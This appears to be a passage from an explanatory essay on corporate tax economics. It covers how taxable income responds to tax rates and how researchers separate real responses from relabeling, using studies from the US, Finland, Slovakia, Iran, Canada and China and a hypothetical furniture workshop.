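Let m be the share of this marginal cost that uses up resources, so that c′(p) = mτ. If a small tax increase leads the firm to move one more dollar, the firm saves τ in tax and pays τ in costs, so it breaks even. The government loses τ in tax but on average gets f′(p) back in fines. The firm and the government together therefore lose τ − f′(p), which equals mτ. If the firm instead earns one dollar less, they lose the full τ.

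Now let T be the total fall in taxable income and R the part that comes from lower real profit. The firm has moved the rest, T − R, on paper, so

lost welfare = τR + mτ(T − R) = τ[mT + (1 − m)R]

The expression in brackets is a weighted average of the taxable income response and the real response. It gives Feldstein's result when m is one. When m is zero, only the real response matters, and avoidance costs society nothing, no matter how much there is.

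The furniture maker's taxable income fell by $17,900, of which $7,900 was a real response. The table multiplies the weighted response by 25 percent, the average of the old and new tax rates.

| m | Weighted response | Lost welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (all the cost is accountants' time) | $17,900 | $4,500 |
| 0.25 | $10,400 | $2,600 |
| 0 (all the cost is fines) | $7,900 | $2,000 |

Chetty's model describes an individual who decides how much to work and how much income to shelter, so applying it to a workshop is only an illustration, but he suggests that the same reasoning holds for companies. If reported corporate profits respond to tax mainly because firms change their reporting in ways that use few resources, the corporate tax causes less waste than the elasticity of profits would imply.

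Transfers can go to other people as well as to the government. An executive who takes untaxed perks instead of salary may ask for a better building, which colleagues and the executive's successor will also enjoy. The part that others enjoy is a cost of avoiding tax for the executive, but it is not a loss to society.

Chetty collected a few prices to estimate how large m is in practice. A business that deals in cash to hide its sales gives up the convenience of card payments, for which firms willingly pay 2 to 4 percent of each transaction. Seven offshore banks charged an average of 0.2 percent to set up and maintain a $1 million account, and six law firms charged about 2 percent to set up a trust of that size. Compared with the top tax rate at the time, about 40 percent, these prices suggest an m of a tenth or less. But people who buy a bigger house or fly first class only because of the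 tax treatment waste as much at the margin as they save in tax, so for them m is one.

The low figures are uncertain because they are average fees, while the formula needs the cost of hiding the last dollar, which may be much higher. If hiding a dollar costs 2 cents and saves 40, something else must be stopping people from hiding more. Although a fine is a transfer, Chetty shows that the added risk of facing one is a resource cost for a cautious taxpayer. He leaves open how to count a guilty conscience.

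People may also stop because they overestimate the cost of avoidance. Chetty added this as another reason Feldstein's formula can fail when the paper appeared in a journal in 2009. Someone who believes that hiding one more dollar would cost 40 cents, when it would really cost 10, stops while the waste from hiding the last dollar is still well below the tax rate. Misjudgments about avoidance are not rare. Most of the high-earning Danes did not know that they could legally save tax by waiting for their pay.

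The elasticity is still the right number for forecasting receipts from the tax itself. In every row of the table, the furniture maker reports about $162,100 and pays $48,600 in tax, instead of the $54,000 it would have paid if it had not reacted. That tax bill is the same whether the cost of the avoidance went to the accountant or the treasury.

### Other taxes and later years

Income that disappears from one tax return often appears on another. Suppose the furniture maker's owner takes $40,000 more in salary, which lowers the firm's profit by the same amount. The firm pays 30 percent on profit and the owner pays 25 percent on salary. The corporate tax brings in $12,000 less and the personal tax $10,000 more, so the government loses $2,000. An economist who looked only at the firm's return would put the loss at $12,000, six times the actual amount.

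Kopczuk thinks the biggest weakness of empirical work on the elasticity is that it neglects such shifts. He writes the revenue from a taxpayer as τB + O, where O stands for all other taxes, including those on dividends, purchases and inheritances. Fines for evasion also belong in O. A higher income tax can change all of these, so the response of B alone is not enough to calculate the change in revenue.

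Revenue also depends on the year in which income appears. The quantity to follow, on Kopczuk's account, is the present value of all revenue, which counts a dollar of tax due later as worth less than a dollar due now:

present value of revenue = sum over all years t of (τₜBₜ + Oₜ) ÷ (1 + i)ᵗ

where i is the interest rate. A firm that holds back $1,000 of income until the rate drops from 30 to 20 percent lowers the first year's revenue by $300, but the government's true loss is only the $111 that the firm gains.

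Slemrod suggested in 1998 that researchers study the present value of corporate and personal taxable income combined. Kopczuk prefers tax revenue because profit and salary are taxed at different rates and cannot simply be added together, whereas a dollar of tax is the same whichever return it comes from.

His correction and Chetty's formula give the same answer when all the transfers go to the government. In the salary example, the owner who shifts one more dollar saves 30 cents of corporate tax and pays 25 cents of personal tax, which is a transfer to the government. If the owner keeps shifting until the last dollar is barely worth the trouble, the trouble costs 5 cents, so m is 5/30, or one-sixth. Only Chetty's formula also covers transfers to other people, such as the colleagues who enjoy the executive's building.

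Some shifts happen all at once. Suppose a corporation with $200,000 of profit pays 34 percent, and its owners would pay 28 percent if it elected S status. The election moves the whole $200,000 and saves $12,000 a year for perhaps $2,000 in legal fees. Corporate taxable income drops to zero, but the waste is one cent per dollar moved, rather than 34 cents. Feldstein's argument assumes that a small change in the tax rate leads to a small change in behavior, and Kopczuk names the changes of legal form after 1986 as a case where that assumption failed.

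Following all revenue is hard, partly because tax agencies rarely link a company's records to those of its owners, let alone to what the owners buy. A large company may have thousands of shareholders, and a tax on it may partly fall on its workers. Profit that one country loses may also appear in another, and the researcher then has to decide whose revenue to count.

Even perfect revenue data would leave out some effects. When a taxpayer gives more to an animal shelter because the gift is deductible, taxable income falls, but the shelter benefits, and no tax return shows by how much.

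### Why it is not a fixed trait of the taxpayer

Feldstein used an elasticity estimated from the 1986 tax reform to judge the 1993 tax increase. For a couple with $180,000 of taxable income, he calculated that the increase would reduce the couple's welfare by $7,461 and the tax they paid by $4,248. That calculation is valid only if the elasticity was the same in both periods. But the 1986 act had removed many deductions and exemptions, so people had fewer ways to reduce their taxable income when rates rose again.

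The furniture maker's elasticity depends heavily on the cost of paper adjustment. It is 0.79 with the paper costs used so far, 1.4 if they are halved, 0.5 if they are doubled, and 0.4 if they are ten times as high. A tax agency could produce any of these figures by changing how often it checks invoices, even if the workshop, its owner and its customers stayed the same.

Slemrod and Kopczuk's 2002 paper models a government that chooses the elasticity along with the tax rate. In their main example, people spread their spending over many goods and the government decides how many to tax. The elasticity, measured after compensating people for the tax, equals the untaxed share of spending. If 40 percent of spending is deductible, the elasticity is 0.4, and taxing half of that deductible spending lowers it to 0.2. A broader base costs more to administer, so the best elasticity is usually not zero.

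A government that takes the current elasticity as given can therefore draw the wrong conclusion about how heavily to tax high incomes. Looking back on the model, Kopczuk explains that when the tax base is fixed and narrow, the best policy may be to tax high incomes less heavily. If the government can also broaden the base, doing so lowers the elasticity, and the best policy may be to tax them more heavily.

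Kopczuk cites evidence that the elasticity does change in this way. In 2005 he found that the response of reported income depends on which deductions are available. In 2024 Bergeron, Tourek and Weigel used randomized tax reductions in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and found that enforcement changes how people respond to property tax rates. Kopczuk concludes that researchers should be careful about attributing responses to preferences and production technology alone. For anyone inferring a firm's aims, a high elasticity may therefore reflect an owner who cares intensely about tax or an ordinary owner in a country with loose rules.

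### What the estimates for companies look like

Feldstein studied individuals. Earlier estimates for companies each covered one country, used different methods, and were sometimes as high as five. *The Elasticity of Corporate Taxable Income Across Countries* (Agostini, Asatryan and colleagues, 2026) applies a single method to tax returns from sixteen countries and finds elasticities from 0.08 to 1.9. The average is 0.79, which happens to match the furniture maker's.

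The method uses a kink that nearly every corporate tax has. A company pays no tax on an extra dollar of income while it is making a loss, but pays the full rate once it has any taxable profit. The amount of bunching at zero taxable income gives the elasticity. Because tax returns are confidential, researchers with access in each country ran the same procedure on that country's data.

In *Corporate tax responsiveness varies across countries*, three members of the team, Patel, Bilicka and Seegert (2026), show how the range of elasticities affects revenue. Their example is a 21 percent tax on $10 trillion of corporate income. Cutting the rate by 0.79 percentage points raises the net-of-tax rate by one percent and costs $79 billion in revenue if companies do not react. With an elasticity of one, taxable income grows by $100 billion, which recovers $21 billion of the lost revenue. By the same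 arithmetic, the cut would cost about $77 billion at the lowest of the sixteen elasticities and $39 billion at the highest.

Patel and colleagues attribute about half of the variation between countries to the design of the tax system. Companies tend to respond more where the rules on losses are flexible or where they have more room to shift income, as Slemrod and Kopczuk's argument implies. But the sample has only sixteen countries, which also differ in their industries and foreign investment.

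Patel and colleagues also estimate that raising one more dollar of corporate tax costs society a few cents in some countries and nearly 80 cents in others. The higher figures do not measure lost production alone, since the elasticity, as they state, does not separate real changes from changes in reporting. Where companies mostly change what they report, and the costs they bear are mostly transfers to others, the true loss could be much smaller.

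An estimate based on companies near zero profit may not hold for very profitable ones, and other methods can give quite different results. *The Corporate Elasticity of Taxable Income* (2020), a study of Swiss tax changes, found that corporate income in a jurisdiction rose by about 3.5 percent over four years when its net-of-tax rate rose by one percent. New, closing and relocating firms accounted for only a small share of this. But because Swiss jurisdictions are close together and set their own rates, some of the response may be profit that companies would otherwise have reported in a nearby jurisdiction.

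About 60 percent of Slovak corporations were paying no income tax when the government introduced a minimum tax in 2014. Small firms not registered for value-added tax owed at least €480 a year, registered small firms owed at least €960, and firms with sales of €500,000 or more owed at least €2,880 (Bukovina, Lichard and colleagues, 2023, *Tax Loss Carry-Forwards and the Elasticity of Corporate Taxable Income*). At the ordinary rate of 22 percent, €480 is the tax on about €2,180 of profit. An unregistered small firm therefore owed the same €480 whether it reported no profit or €2,180, so it no longer saved tax by reporting less than that.

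In *Corporate Minimum Tax and the Elasticity of Taxable Income*, Bukovina, Lichard and colleagues (2025) found that many companies moved at once from reporting zero to bunching at the floors set by a new minimum tax. The implied elasticities ranged from 0.33 to 2.28 across groups of firms. Few firms closed, and Bukovina and colleagues conclude that the minimum tax raised revenue while reducing the overall waste from the corporate tax.

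Thousands of small firms are unlikely to have suddenly become just profitable enough to owe €480. They had probably been earning the money all along. The 2023 draft finds enough firms missing at zero to account for the whole cluster at the new floors, and considers this consistent with widespread avoidance or evasion before the reform.

The Slovak returns also show that the elasticity depends on which line the researcher uses. From 2015, a firm could credit the extra it had paid because of the minimum tax against later tax above the minimum. A registered small firm that owed €680 under the ordinary rules in 2014 had to pay another €280 to reach its €960 minimum. If it owed €1,100 the next year, it could use €140 of that credit to reduce its bill to the €960 minimum.

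The 2023 draft estimated elasticities for the same companies in the same years, before and after firms applied these credits. The estimates rose from 1.13 to 1.44 for the smallest firms, from 0.41 to 0.75 for the middle group, and from 0.03 to 0.12 for the largest. (The published article reports different figures.) The draft attributed 50 to 61 percent of the higher estimate for the largest firms to moving tax between years, but only 8 to 20 percent for the smallest.

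### Two workshops with the same elasticity

Suppose two workshops each report $180,000 of profit when the tax rate is 20 percent and $162,100 when it is 30 percent. Both have an elasticity of 0.79 and pay the same tax.

The first firm has a lease and contracts that fix how much it produces. It earns $215,700 in both years and keeps all its carpenters. Its bookkeeper moved $35,700 of those earnings off the tax return under the old tax and moves $53,600 off it under the new one.

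The second firm sells only to a ministry that publishes each invoice, so its bookkeeper cannot move any income and the firm reports what it earns. Its profit has fallen because it has given up about a fifth of its capital and some of its carpenters have left.

If the first workshop's paper costs are all accountants' time, the tax increase wastes about $4,500 in each case. Feldstein's argument is then correct, and an economist can calculate the lost welfare without telling the two workshops apart. But the difference matters for predicting what each firm will do next. If the tax agency started checking every invoice, the first workshop's elasticity would drop to zero, while the second's would stay at 0.79. An economist can't tell which workshop is which from their reported profits or from the elasticity calculated from them.

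## How have researchers separated real responses from relabeling in tax data?

To tell the two workshops apart, an economist needs some figure besides taxable income, such as sales. The first workshop sells as many tables after the tax increase as before, so its reported profit shrinks relative to its sales, while the second workshop's sales and profit shrink together. The owner's personal tax return, a record of income that the bookkeeper had no reason to alter, or the separate lines of the company's own return might also help. Researchers have tried all of these, and each requires an assumption that they can only partly check with the data.

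### Profit margins at a threshold

Coles and colleagues studied the tax returns that American corporations filed for 2004 to 2014. Nearly all are private and most are tiny, with the median private corporation taking in $229,000 a year and owning $85,000 of assets. They first measured how much taxable income falls when the tax rate rises, and then used the relation between profit and sales to split the fall into a real part and an accounting part.

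The measurement uses the kink at zero taxable income, where the tax rate at the time rose from 0 to 15 percent. Many corporations bunch at zero, but the size of the bunch alone is not enough to calculate an elasticity.

Suppose profit is taxed at 20 percent up to $100,000 and at 30 percent above that, and the higher rate leads 1,000 firms to report exactly $100,000 instead of more. If 100 firms would otherwise have reported profits in each $1,000 range above the threshold, the 1,000 firms came from between $100,000 and $110,000. The firm that moved farthest cut its reported profit by about 10 percent in response to a 12.5 percent fall in the net-of-tax rate, so the elasticity is about 0.8. If 500 firms would have been in each $1,000 range, the 1,000 firms came from a range only $2,000 wide, and the elasticity is 0.16. The same bunch is consistent with both elasticities, because the economist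 can't observe how many firms would have been in each range without the higher rate.

Sören Blomquist and Whitney Newey proved a general version of this in 2017. *Better Bunching, Nicer Notching* (2021) explains their result: a single kink gives one equation with two unknowns, the elasticity and the distribution of incomes that would exist without the kink. Researchers usually estimate that distribution by fitting a smooth curve to the number of taxpayers on either side of the threshold. The estimated elasticity then depends on the shape of curve they chose.

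Researchers can better estimate the missing number from a group of taxpayers who do not face the threshold. They can often find such a group in another period or jurisdiction, according to *Partial Identification from Bunching at Kinks and Notches* (2022). Coles and colleagues used companies' past losses to find one in the same country and years.

An American company can carry a loss forward and deduct it from a later year's profit. A company with $10,250 of unused losses therefore starts to owe tax when this year's profit passes $10,250, while a company with $12,250 of losses can earn another $2,000 first. Each group clusters at the profit where its tax starts, and the second group shows no cluster at $10,250. Coles and colleagues could therefore use the second group to estimate how many firms would earn between $10,250 and $12,250 if no tax started in that range. They repeated the comparison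 at 201 points between $5,000 and $15,000 and averaged the results.

This assumes that slightly larger past losses make no other difference to how much profit a company reports this year. That is plausible, because a company cannot change its past losses in response to this year's tax bill, and the groups look alike in other ways. Near the bottom of the range, the companies at their threshold had average income of $237,000 before deductions and average assets of $75,000, against $242,000 and $79,000 in the control group. The control group largely meets Blomquist and Newey's objection, because it replaces the curve with a count of actual companies. The result still applies only to companies with small profits and some past losses, although more than half of private corporations have past losses to carry forward in any given year.

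The threshold reduced taxable income by 8.9 percent. Coles and colleagues divided this by the percentage change in the net-of-tax rate to get an elasticity. The official tax rate jumps from 0 to 15 percent at the threshold, which lowers the net-of-tax rate by about 16 percent and gives an elasticity of 0.55. But a company below the threshold also faces an expected tax on its next dollar, because that dollar uses up a past loss that might have saved tax later. Coles and colleagues put this expected tax at between 5 and 7.5 percent. When it is included, the net-of-tax rate falls by about 10 percent at the threshold, and the elasticity is 0.91.

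When the net-of-tax rate falls by 10 percent, taxable income falls by 9.1 percent. Coles and colleagues attribute 3.0 percentage points of that drop to real responses and 6.1 to accounting.

Coles and colleagues assumed that when a company really shrinks, its sales, costs and profit all fall by the same percentage, so its profit margin, the ratio of profit to sales, stays the same. If the company instead delays an invoice or finds another deduction, profit falls by a larger percentage than sales, and the margin falls. They compared the margins of companies below the threshold with those of companies at or above it, holding current income and past losses constant. They counted the difference in margins, about 6 percent, as the accounting response and the rest of the fall in taxable income as the real response. The accounting response includes changes in timing, relabeling and evasion, which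 this method cannot separate.

The real response is calculated as a remainder, so any error in the accounting estimate changes it by the same amount. The assumption has to hold very precisely because these companies have thin margins. Suppose a company has $237,000 of income and $230,000 of costs. If it shrinks by 1 percent but can cut its costs by only 0.9 percent, perhaps because the rent is fixed, its profit falls by about 4 percent and its margin by about 3 percent. The method would then classify three-quarters of a purely real response as accounting.

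Coles and colleagues tested the assumption that deductions normally change in proportion to revenue. They looked at companies that stayed below the threshold for two years in a row and so had little reason to adjust their returns. In about five million observations, a 1 percent change in revenue was associated with a 1.007 percent change in deductions. They also compared margins on either side of four arbitrary income levels where no tax rate changes, and found no difference. These checks support the assumption for ordinary changes in revenue, but they are less informative about a company that shrinks because of a tax. Such a company would probably refuse its least profitable orders first, which would raise its margin. The higher margin would hide some of the accounting response and make the real response look too large.

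The results for different bookkeeping methods are another reason for caution. A small American company can record income either when the cash arrives or when it earns the money. Companies that use cash accounting have more freedom over dates, so they should show a larger accounting response. Theirs is 6.6 percent of taxable income, against 5.6 percent for the others. But the gap in estimated real responses is even wider, at 3.1 percent against 1.6, and a bookkeeping method should not affect how much equipment a firm buys. Either the two groups differ in other ways, or some changes in timing have been counted as real responses. The estimate of 1.6 percent is also too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

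### Following income onto other tax returns

A lower profit margin does not show where the missing profit went. After the 1986 tax act, for example, firms that elected S corporation status moved their profit onto their owners' personal returns. Kopczuk calls these responses "massive", but a researcher who looked only at personal returns could have mistaken them for a surge in new business activity among the rich.

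Gordon and Slemrod (1998), in *Are "Real" Responses to Taxes Simply Income Shifting*, asked whether the growth in high earners' share of personal income in the United States over the preceding decades had the same cause as the decline in corporate profitability. Corporate income had once been taxed more lightly than personal income, but as the gap between the rates narrowed, owners had less reason to leave income in a company. Using national figures from 1965 onward, Gordon and Slemrod found that a substantial amount of income had shifted from corporate to personal returns, and that the shifts occurred when corporate rates rose relative to personal ones.

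National totals capture income moved between corporate and individual tax returns by any method, whether owners change the company's legal status or just pay themselves larger salaries. But the totals also reflect many other changes over the same decades. Slemrod notes that income inequality surged again in the mid-1990s, when no change in the tax structure could explain it. A rise in the incomes that rich people report after a tax cut may therefore have little to do with the cut.

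Records that link each company to its owner allow a closer comparison. *The Elasticity of Taxable Income and Income-Shifting* (Harju and Matikka, 2014) uses such records from Finland. The owner of a private Finnish company can take money out of it as wages or dividends, and has almost complete legal freedom to choose between them. Wages and dividends have separate tax schedules, so the right mix can save the owner a good deal of tax.

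A 2005 reform changed the dividend tax by different amounts for otherwise similar owners, depending on their companies' net assets. For an owner with €30,000 of dividends and no wages, the marginal rate rose from 42.3 to 46.7 percent if the company had no net assets, and fell from 29 to 26 percent if it had €1 million. Municipalities also changed their tax rates on wages at different times. Harju and Matikka compared the incomes of about 14,000 owners in 2002 and 2007. They skipped the years in between because many owners, expecting the reform, had paid themselves extra dividends before it took effect.

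If the net-of-tax rates on wages and dividends change by the same percentage, an owner has no new reason to replace one with the other. Harju and Matikka therefore treated the response to a common change as real and the response to a change in the gap as shifting. With τ_D as the tax rate on dividends and τ_W as the rate on wages, they estimated

change in ln(dividends) = a × change in ln(1 − τ_D) + b × change in [ln(1 − τ_D) − ln(1 − τ_W)]

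along with controls for the owner's and the company's characteristics. Here a is the real elasticity and b the shifting elasticity. If only the dividend tax changes, both terms change, and the total response is a + b.

They found a real elasticity of 0.52 and a shifting elasticity of 1.47, so shifting makes up almost three-quarters of the total response of 1.99. A standard estimate that ignored the wage tax gave 1.65 and could not separate the two responses. Accounting for the tax that owners pay on shifted income also lowered the estimated waste from a dividend tax increase, from about 90 cents to 40 cents for each euro that the increase would raise if nobody reacted.

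In euros, the response looks less like a simple exchange of wages for dividends. At the sample averages, a 1 percent rise in the net-of-tax rate on dividends is associated with about €420 more in dividends and about €110 less in wages. Converting percentage estimates at the averages is inexact, but the difference suggests that much of the extra dividend money came from somewhere other than wages. Harju and Matikka's separate estimate for wages and dividends combined, an elasticity of 0.69, also suggests this.

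The extra money may have come from new business, or it may be profit that the company would otherwise have kept for a later year. This method would count the second case as a real response, although only the timing changed. Owners can also take more of their income as perks or leave it off their returns. Harju and Matikka acknowledge these possibilities, so they also examined figures that do not depend on how or when an owner takes money out. When the net-of-tax rate on dividends rose by 1 percent, the company's sales rose by 0.29 percent, its profit before wages by 0.34 percent, and its fixed assets, such as machinery and buildings, by 0.33 percent. The estimate for sales is only weakly significant, and an owner who hides sales to avoid tax would produce a similar result. But the rise in fixed assets would be harder to explain unless some of the response was real.

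The Finnish shifting share is close to the two-thirds that Coles and colleagues attribute to accounting, but the two figures measure different things. Coles and colleagues count a larger salary for an American owner as an accounting response because it lowers the company's profit margin, even though the owner pays tax on the salary. If a Finnish owner leaves dividends in the company for a year and changes nothing about the business, Harju and Matikka may count a real response. The similarity between the two shares is therefore not evidence that relabeling generally accounts for two-thirds of responses.

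### A second record of the same income

Researchers cannot follow hidden income from one tax return to another because it does not appear on any return. To detect it, they need other evidence that the taxpayer had less reason to falsify.

One way to separate real responses from relabeling is to compare people's reported earnings with their spending. In 2001 Russia replaced income tax rates of 12, 20 and 30 percent with a flat rate of 13 percent. If the lower rate led people to work more, their spending should have risen along with their reported earnings, but if it only led them to stop hiding income, their spending should have stayed about the same. Yuriy Gorodnichenko, Jorge Martinez-Vazquez and Klara Sabirianova Peter tested this in *Myth and Reality of Flat Tax Reform* (2009), using a survey that followed Russian households from 1998 to 2004. They found that the gap between spending and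 reported earnings shrank among people whose tax rate had fallen, and that any gain in productivity was small compared with this fall in evasion.

The comparison assumes that the reform did not otherwise change how people save and borrow. A family that expects to pay less tax for years may start spending more right away, which would widen the gap between its spending and its reported income even if it hides nothing.

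For companies, the second record can be a return for a different tax. *Rewarding Nominal Growth* (Dashtimanesh and Vesal, 2025) uses such a return to study a tax cut in Iran that gave firms a reason to overstate their income. Iranian companies normally pay 25 percent of their taxable income in tax. Since 2014, a company has been able to lower its rate by one percentage point for every 10 percent growth in its taxable income over the previous year, up to five points.

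Suppose a company's taxable income was 100 million rials last year and is 145 million this year. Because its income grew by 45 percent, its tax rate is 21 percent and it owes 30.45 million. If it reports an extra 5 million rials that it didn't earn, its growth reaches 50 percent, its rate drops to 20 percent, and it owes 30 million, a saving of 450,000 rials. Likewise, any company whose income really grew by between 43 and 50 percent would save tax this year by reporting 50 percent growth.

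A cluster of companies appeared at 50 percent, and the cluster grew over the years. Some of these companies may have reached the figure honestly. Inflation was as high as 45.8 percent in one year, so a company could come close to 50 percent without selling more, and might have reached it with a little extra work.

Dashtimanesh and Vesal therefore checked these companies' value-added tax returns. Value-added tax applies to the difference between a firm's sales and its purchases from other firms, so a growing business should usually show growth on both its corporate income tax and value-added tax returns. Iranian officials mostly audited the two taxes separately, without access to each other's records, so a company that inflated its corporate income had little need to inflate its value added to match.

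At the 50 percent threshold, value added grew by 11.09 percentage points less among companies that applied for the tax cut than among companies that reported the same growth in taxable income but did not apply. The comparison group is important because some companies may aim for a round number like 50 percent whether or not it saves them tax. Dashtimanesh and Vesal point out that some companies that did not apply may also have aimed for 50 percent because of the policy, which would distort the comparison.

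The 11-point difference is good evidence that some of the reported growth took place only on paper, but it does not show how the difference arose. Companies may have invented income, as in the example. They may also have reclassified it. Iranian law exempts certain kinds of income from the corporate tax, and companies that applied for the cut reported a smaller share of their profit as exempt. Moving profit out of an exempt category is relabeling, because it raises taxable income without changing value added. Companies could also have put off deductible expenses until the following year. A real response could have contributed too, because firms pay wages out of value added, and a company that cut its wage bill could show more profit without more value added.

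Companies also employed more workers in the year they first applied and in later years. Dashtimanesh and Vesal suggest that the policy may have encouraged some real growth along with the false reporting. The evidence for real growth is weaker than the evidence from the comparison at the threshold. A company benefits from applying only in a year when its income has grown, so companies that were about to expand anyway would tend to apply just as they started hiring. Dashtimanesh and Vesal found no difference between applicants and other companies in earlier years, but that does not rule out this explanation.

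### Reading the return line by line

A company can lower its taxable income by reporting higher running costs or by buying equipment, which appear on separate parts of its tax return. *Investment Responses to a Corporate Tax Kink* (2025), a Statistics Canada study, used both items to examine why small Canadian companies bunch at the income threshold where their reduced tax rate ends. That threshold was $500,000 from 2009 to 2019. The study sorted companies by taxable income into groups $1,000 wide and calculated each group's average costs and equipment purchases. If companies didn't respond to the tax, these averages should change smoothly from one group to the next.

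Both were unusually high around $500,000. The study estimates that 77 percent of the companies that bunched there used higher running costs to do so, 48 to 70 percent used machinery, and 29 to 50 percent used vehicles. The ranges depend on whether the study counts purchases or depreciation deductions. The percentages add up to more than 100 because one company can use several of these methods.

The types of assets companies bought fit a tax motive. Companies can deduct running costs in full in the same year, but they have to spread the cost of assets such as vehicles and buildings over several years. On average, they could deduct about 31 percent of the value of a vehicle in a year, 28 percent for machinery and only 6 percent for a building. Average spending on vehicles and machinery jumped at the threshold, but the study found no significant jump for buildings. Companies at the threshold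 were also less likely than expected to buy intangible assets.

The averages alone could be misleading, because a company that would otherwise have reported $550,000 is probably larger than one that naturally earns $500,000. If it leaves $50,000 of sales out of its books, it joins the $500,000 group and raises that group's average costs, equipment purchases and number of workers without buying or hiring more. The study does find more employees per company at the threshold, but notes that this does not show whether the companies hired them because of the tax. Larger companies would be expected to spend more on buildings as well as on trucks, however, so the concentration on assets with fast deductions suggests that some companies did buy equipment to lower their tax.

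Such a purchase is a real response, since a dealer sells a truck that would otherwise have stayed on the lot. But if the company would have bought the same truck three months later, only the timing has changed. The owner may also use the truck mainly for family trips, so that a private purchase is relabeled as a business expense. The study does not establish whether the purchases were productive investment or for personal use, and the line for vehicles looks the same in both cases.

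The companies that bunched accounted for less than 1 percent of investment by small Canadian companies in most years, so the effect on the economy is small in any case. The response also depends on the threshold. An earlier British study by Anne Brockmeyer, whose method the Canadian study follows, found that companies near a £10,000 threshold bought more short-lived machinery, while those near a £300,000 threshold did not change their investment.

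### What each method can separate

| Method | What it separates | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Bunching with a control group, then profit margins | Changes in the size of the business from all changes on paper, including timing | The real response is a remainder, and it is correct only if sales and costs shrink in proportion |
| Following income across tax bases | Income that moves to another tax return from a change in total income | Retained profits, perks and hidden income can pass for real responses |
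| Comparing reported income with a second record | Changes in reported income from changes in the underlying activity | The two records measure different things, so they can diverge without false reporting |
| Reading the return line by line | Which costs and purchases taxpayers used to change their taxable income | The return does not show whether an expense was genuine or what a purchase was for |

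## When a tax break raises reported research spending, how much of it is new research?

If a government cuts taxes for firms that do research, a furniture maker can hire someone to test new joints, or it can report the salary of the engineer who maintains its saws as research spending. The research spending on its tax return can rise by the same amount either way.

China's accounting rules treat research as one kind of administrative expense, so when a firm relabels an office cost as research, its reported research spending rises and its other administrative expenses fall. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*, used this pattern in tax returns to estimate how much of the reported research was real.

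### A lower tax rate above a threshold

Under China's InnoCom program, firms that the government certified as high-tech paid 15 percent tax on their profits. Before 2008, other Chinese-owned firms paid 33 percent, and a firm had to spend at least 5 percent of its sales on research to qualify. A 2008 reform lowered the ordinary rate to 25 percent and made the research requirement depend on sales. Firms with sales below 50 million yuan (about $8 million) had to spend at least 6 percent, those with sales between 50 and 200 million at least 4 percent, and larger firms at least 3 percent. Applicants also had to pass a special audit and meet other conditions, such as having enough employees with college degrees.

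The lower rate applied to all of a firm's profit, so the total tax bill dropped at the threshold. Suppose a company with sales of 300 million yuan earns 30 million in profit and spends 6 million on research, or 2 percent of sales. It needs another 3 million to reach its threshold. The table shows its choices in millions of yuan, ignoring the cost of applying.

| Choice | Reported research | Profit before tax | Tax | Profit after tax |
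|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at 2 percent | 6 | 30 | 7.5 | 22.5 |
| Spend 3 million on research that leads nowhere | 9 | 27 | 4.05 | 22.95 |
| Rename 3 million of office costs | 9 | 30 | 4.5 | 25.5 |

The company gains by reaching the threshold even if the extra research is worthless. It gains much more by relabeling other spending as research, unless it expects the tax agency to catch it.

Chen and colleagues studied tax returns for 2008 to 2011 from about 300,000 manufacturing firms a year, 8 percent of which reported any research. In 2011 small firms bunched at 6 percent, medium firms at 4 percent and large firms at 3 percent, and no group bunched at another group's threshold. Large foreign-owned firms showed no clear bunching before 2008, when they already paid tax at only 15 to 24 percent and so had little reason to join the program. After the reform abolished their special rates, they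 also bunched at 3 percent.

Among firms close enough to the threshold to respond, the program raised reported research in 2011 by an estimated 25 percent for large firms, 17 percent for medium firms and 10 percent for small ones. These averages include many firms that did not respond. About half of the large firms that could have moved up to the threshold stayed below it, perhaps because they could not meet the other conditions.

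### The missing office costs

Administrative expenses other than research, such as managers' salaries, business travel and office equipment, drop abruptly at each threshold. The drop is 0.8 percent of sales for large firms, about a quarter of the research spending they need to qualify. It is 1.3 percent for medium firms and 1.4 percent for small ones.

Firms could also have reached the threshold by inventing expenses or by hiding sales, which would make the same research spending a larger share of reported sales. But Chinese tax officials keep records of the invoices that firms send one another, which makes both kinds of misreporting harder. Chen and colleagues found no drop at the thresholds in sales or in costs outside the administrative category.

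The drop in office costs could have happened without false reporting. A firm may have cut its travel budget to pay for a laboratory, or kept better records and found research that it had been listing as administration. Chen and colleagues therefore repeated their main analysis assuming that a quarter of the drop was real, and most of their estimates barely changed.

A more serious problem is that the drop comes from comparing different firms. Those that join the program tend to be more productive and have better research projects than those that stay out, so their office costs might have differed anyway. To estimate what each firm would have done without the program, Chen and colleagues needed a model of how firms choose.

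### Two ways to reach the threshold

In the model, research raises a firm's productivity, meaning how much it produces from given inputs, in the following period:

ln(later productivity) = ρ × ln(current productivity) + ε × ln(real research) + chance

Here ρ measures how much of a firm's current productivity lasts, and ε is the percentage by which productivity rises when real research rises by 1 percent.

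The cost of real research includes the money spent and an adjustment cost, which rises with the square of research as a share of sales. The adjustment cost varies between firms and is low, for example, for a drug company with several promising compounds and high for a brickmaker with no new ideas to test.

Relabeling has a separate cost, the risk that the tax authority will detect and punish it. If δ is the share of a firm's reported research that is relabeled, this cost is

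reported research × (e^(ηδ) − 1) ÷ η

where η determines how steeply the cost rises. Chen and colleagues estimate η at about 6.8. When a tenth of the reported research is relabeled, relabeling another yuan costs about twice as much as relabeling the first one did. When a quarter is relabeled, it costs more than five times as much. A firm can therefore rename a few business trips fairly safely, but not the whole head office.

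A firm that reports just enough to qualify can replace a relabeled yuan with a yuan of real research. It keeps doing so until

cost of one more yuan of real research = later profit from that research + relabeling cost avoided

This model predicts that firms joining the program will generally do more real research than before, even if they also relabel, for two reasons. Real research makes a firm's remaining false claims safer, which is Slemrod's avoidance-facilitating effect. Research is also worth more to a firm that will pay a lower tax rate on the resulting profit. In the simpler model of the furniture maker, by contrast, paper adjustments had no effect on investment.

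Chen and colleagues simulated 30,000 firms and chose the values of ε, η and the other costs that made the simulated firms most like China's large firms, which do more than 80 percent of the research. They compared simulated and actual firms on the spread of research spending, the productivity of firms on each side of the threshold and the drop in administrative expenses. The estimate of η depends mostly on that drop.

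### Less than a third of the increase

In the model, relabeling accounts for 24.2 percent of reported research on average. The share ranges from 4.3 percent at the tenth percentile of firms to 42.3 percent at the ninetieth, and it is highest among firms with few good projects. Real research also increased, by 16.4 percent at the median firm.

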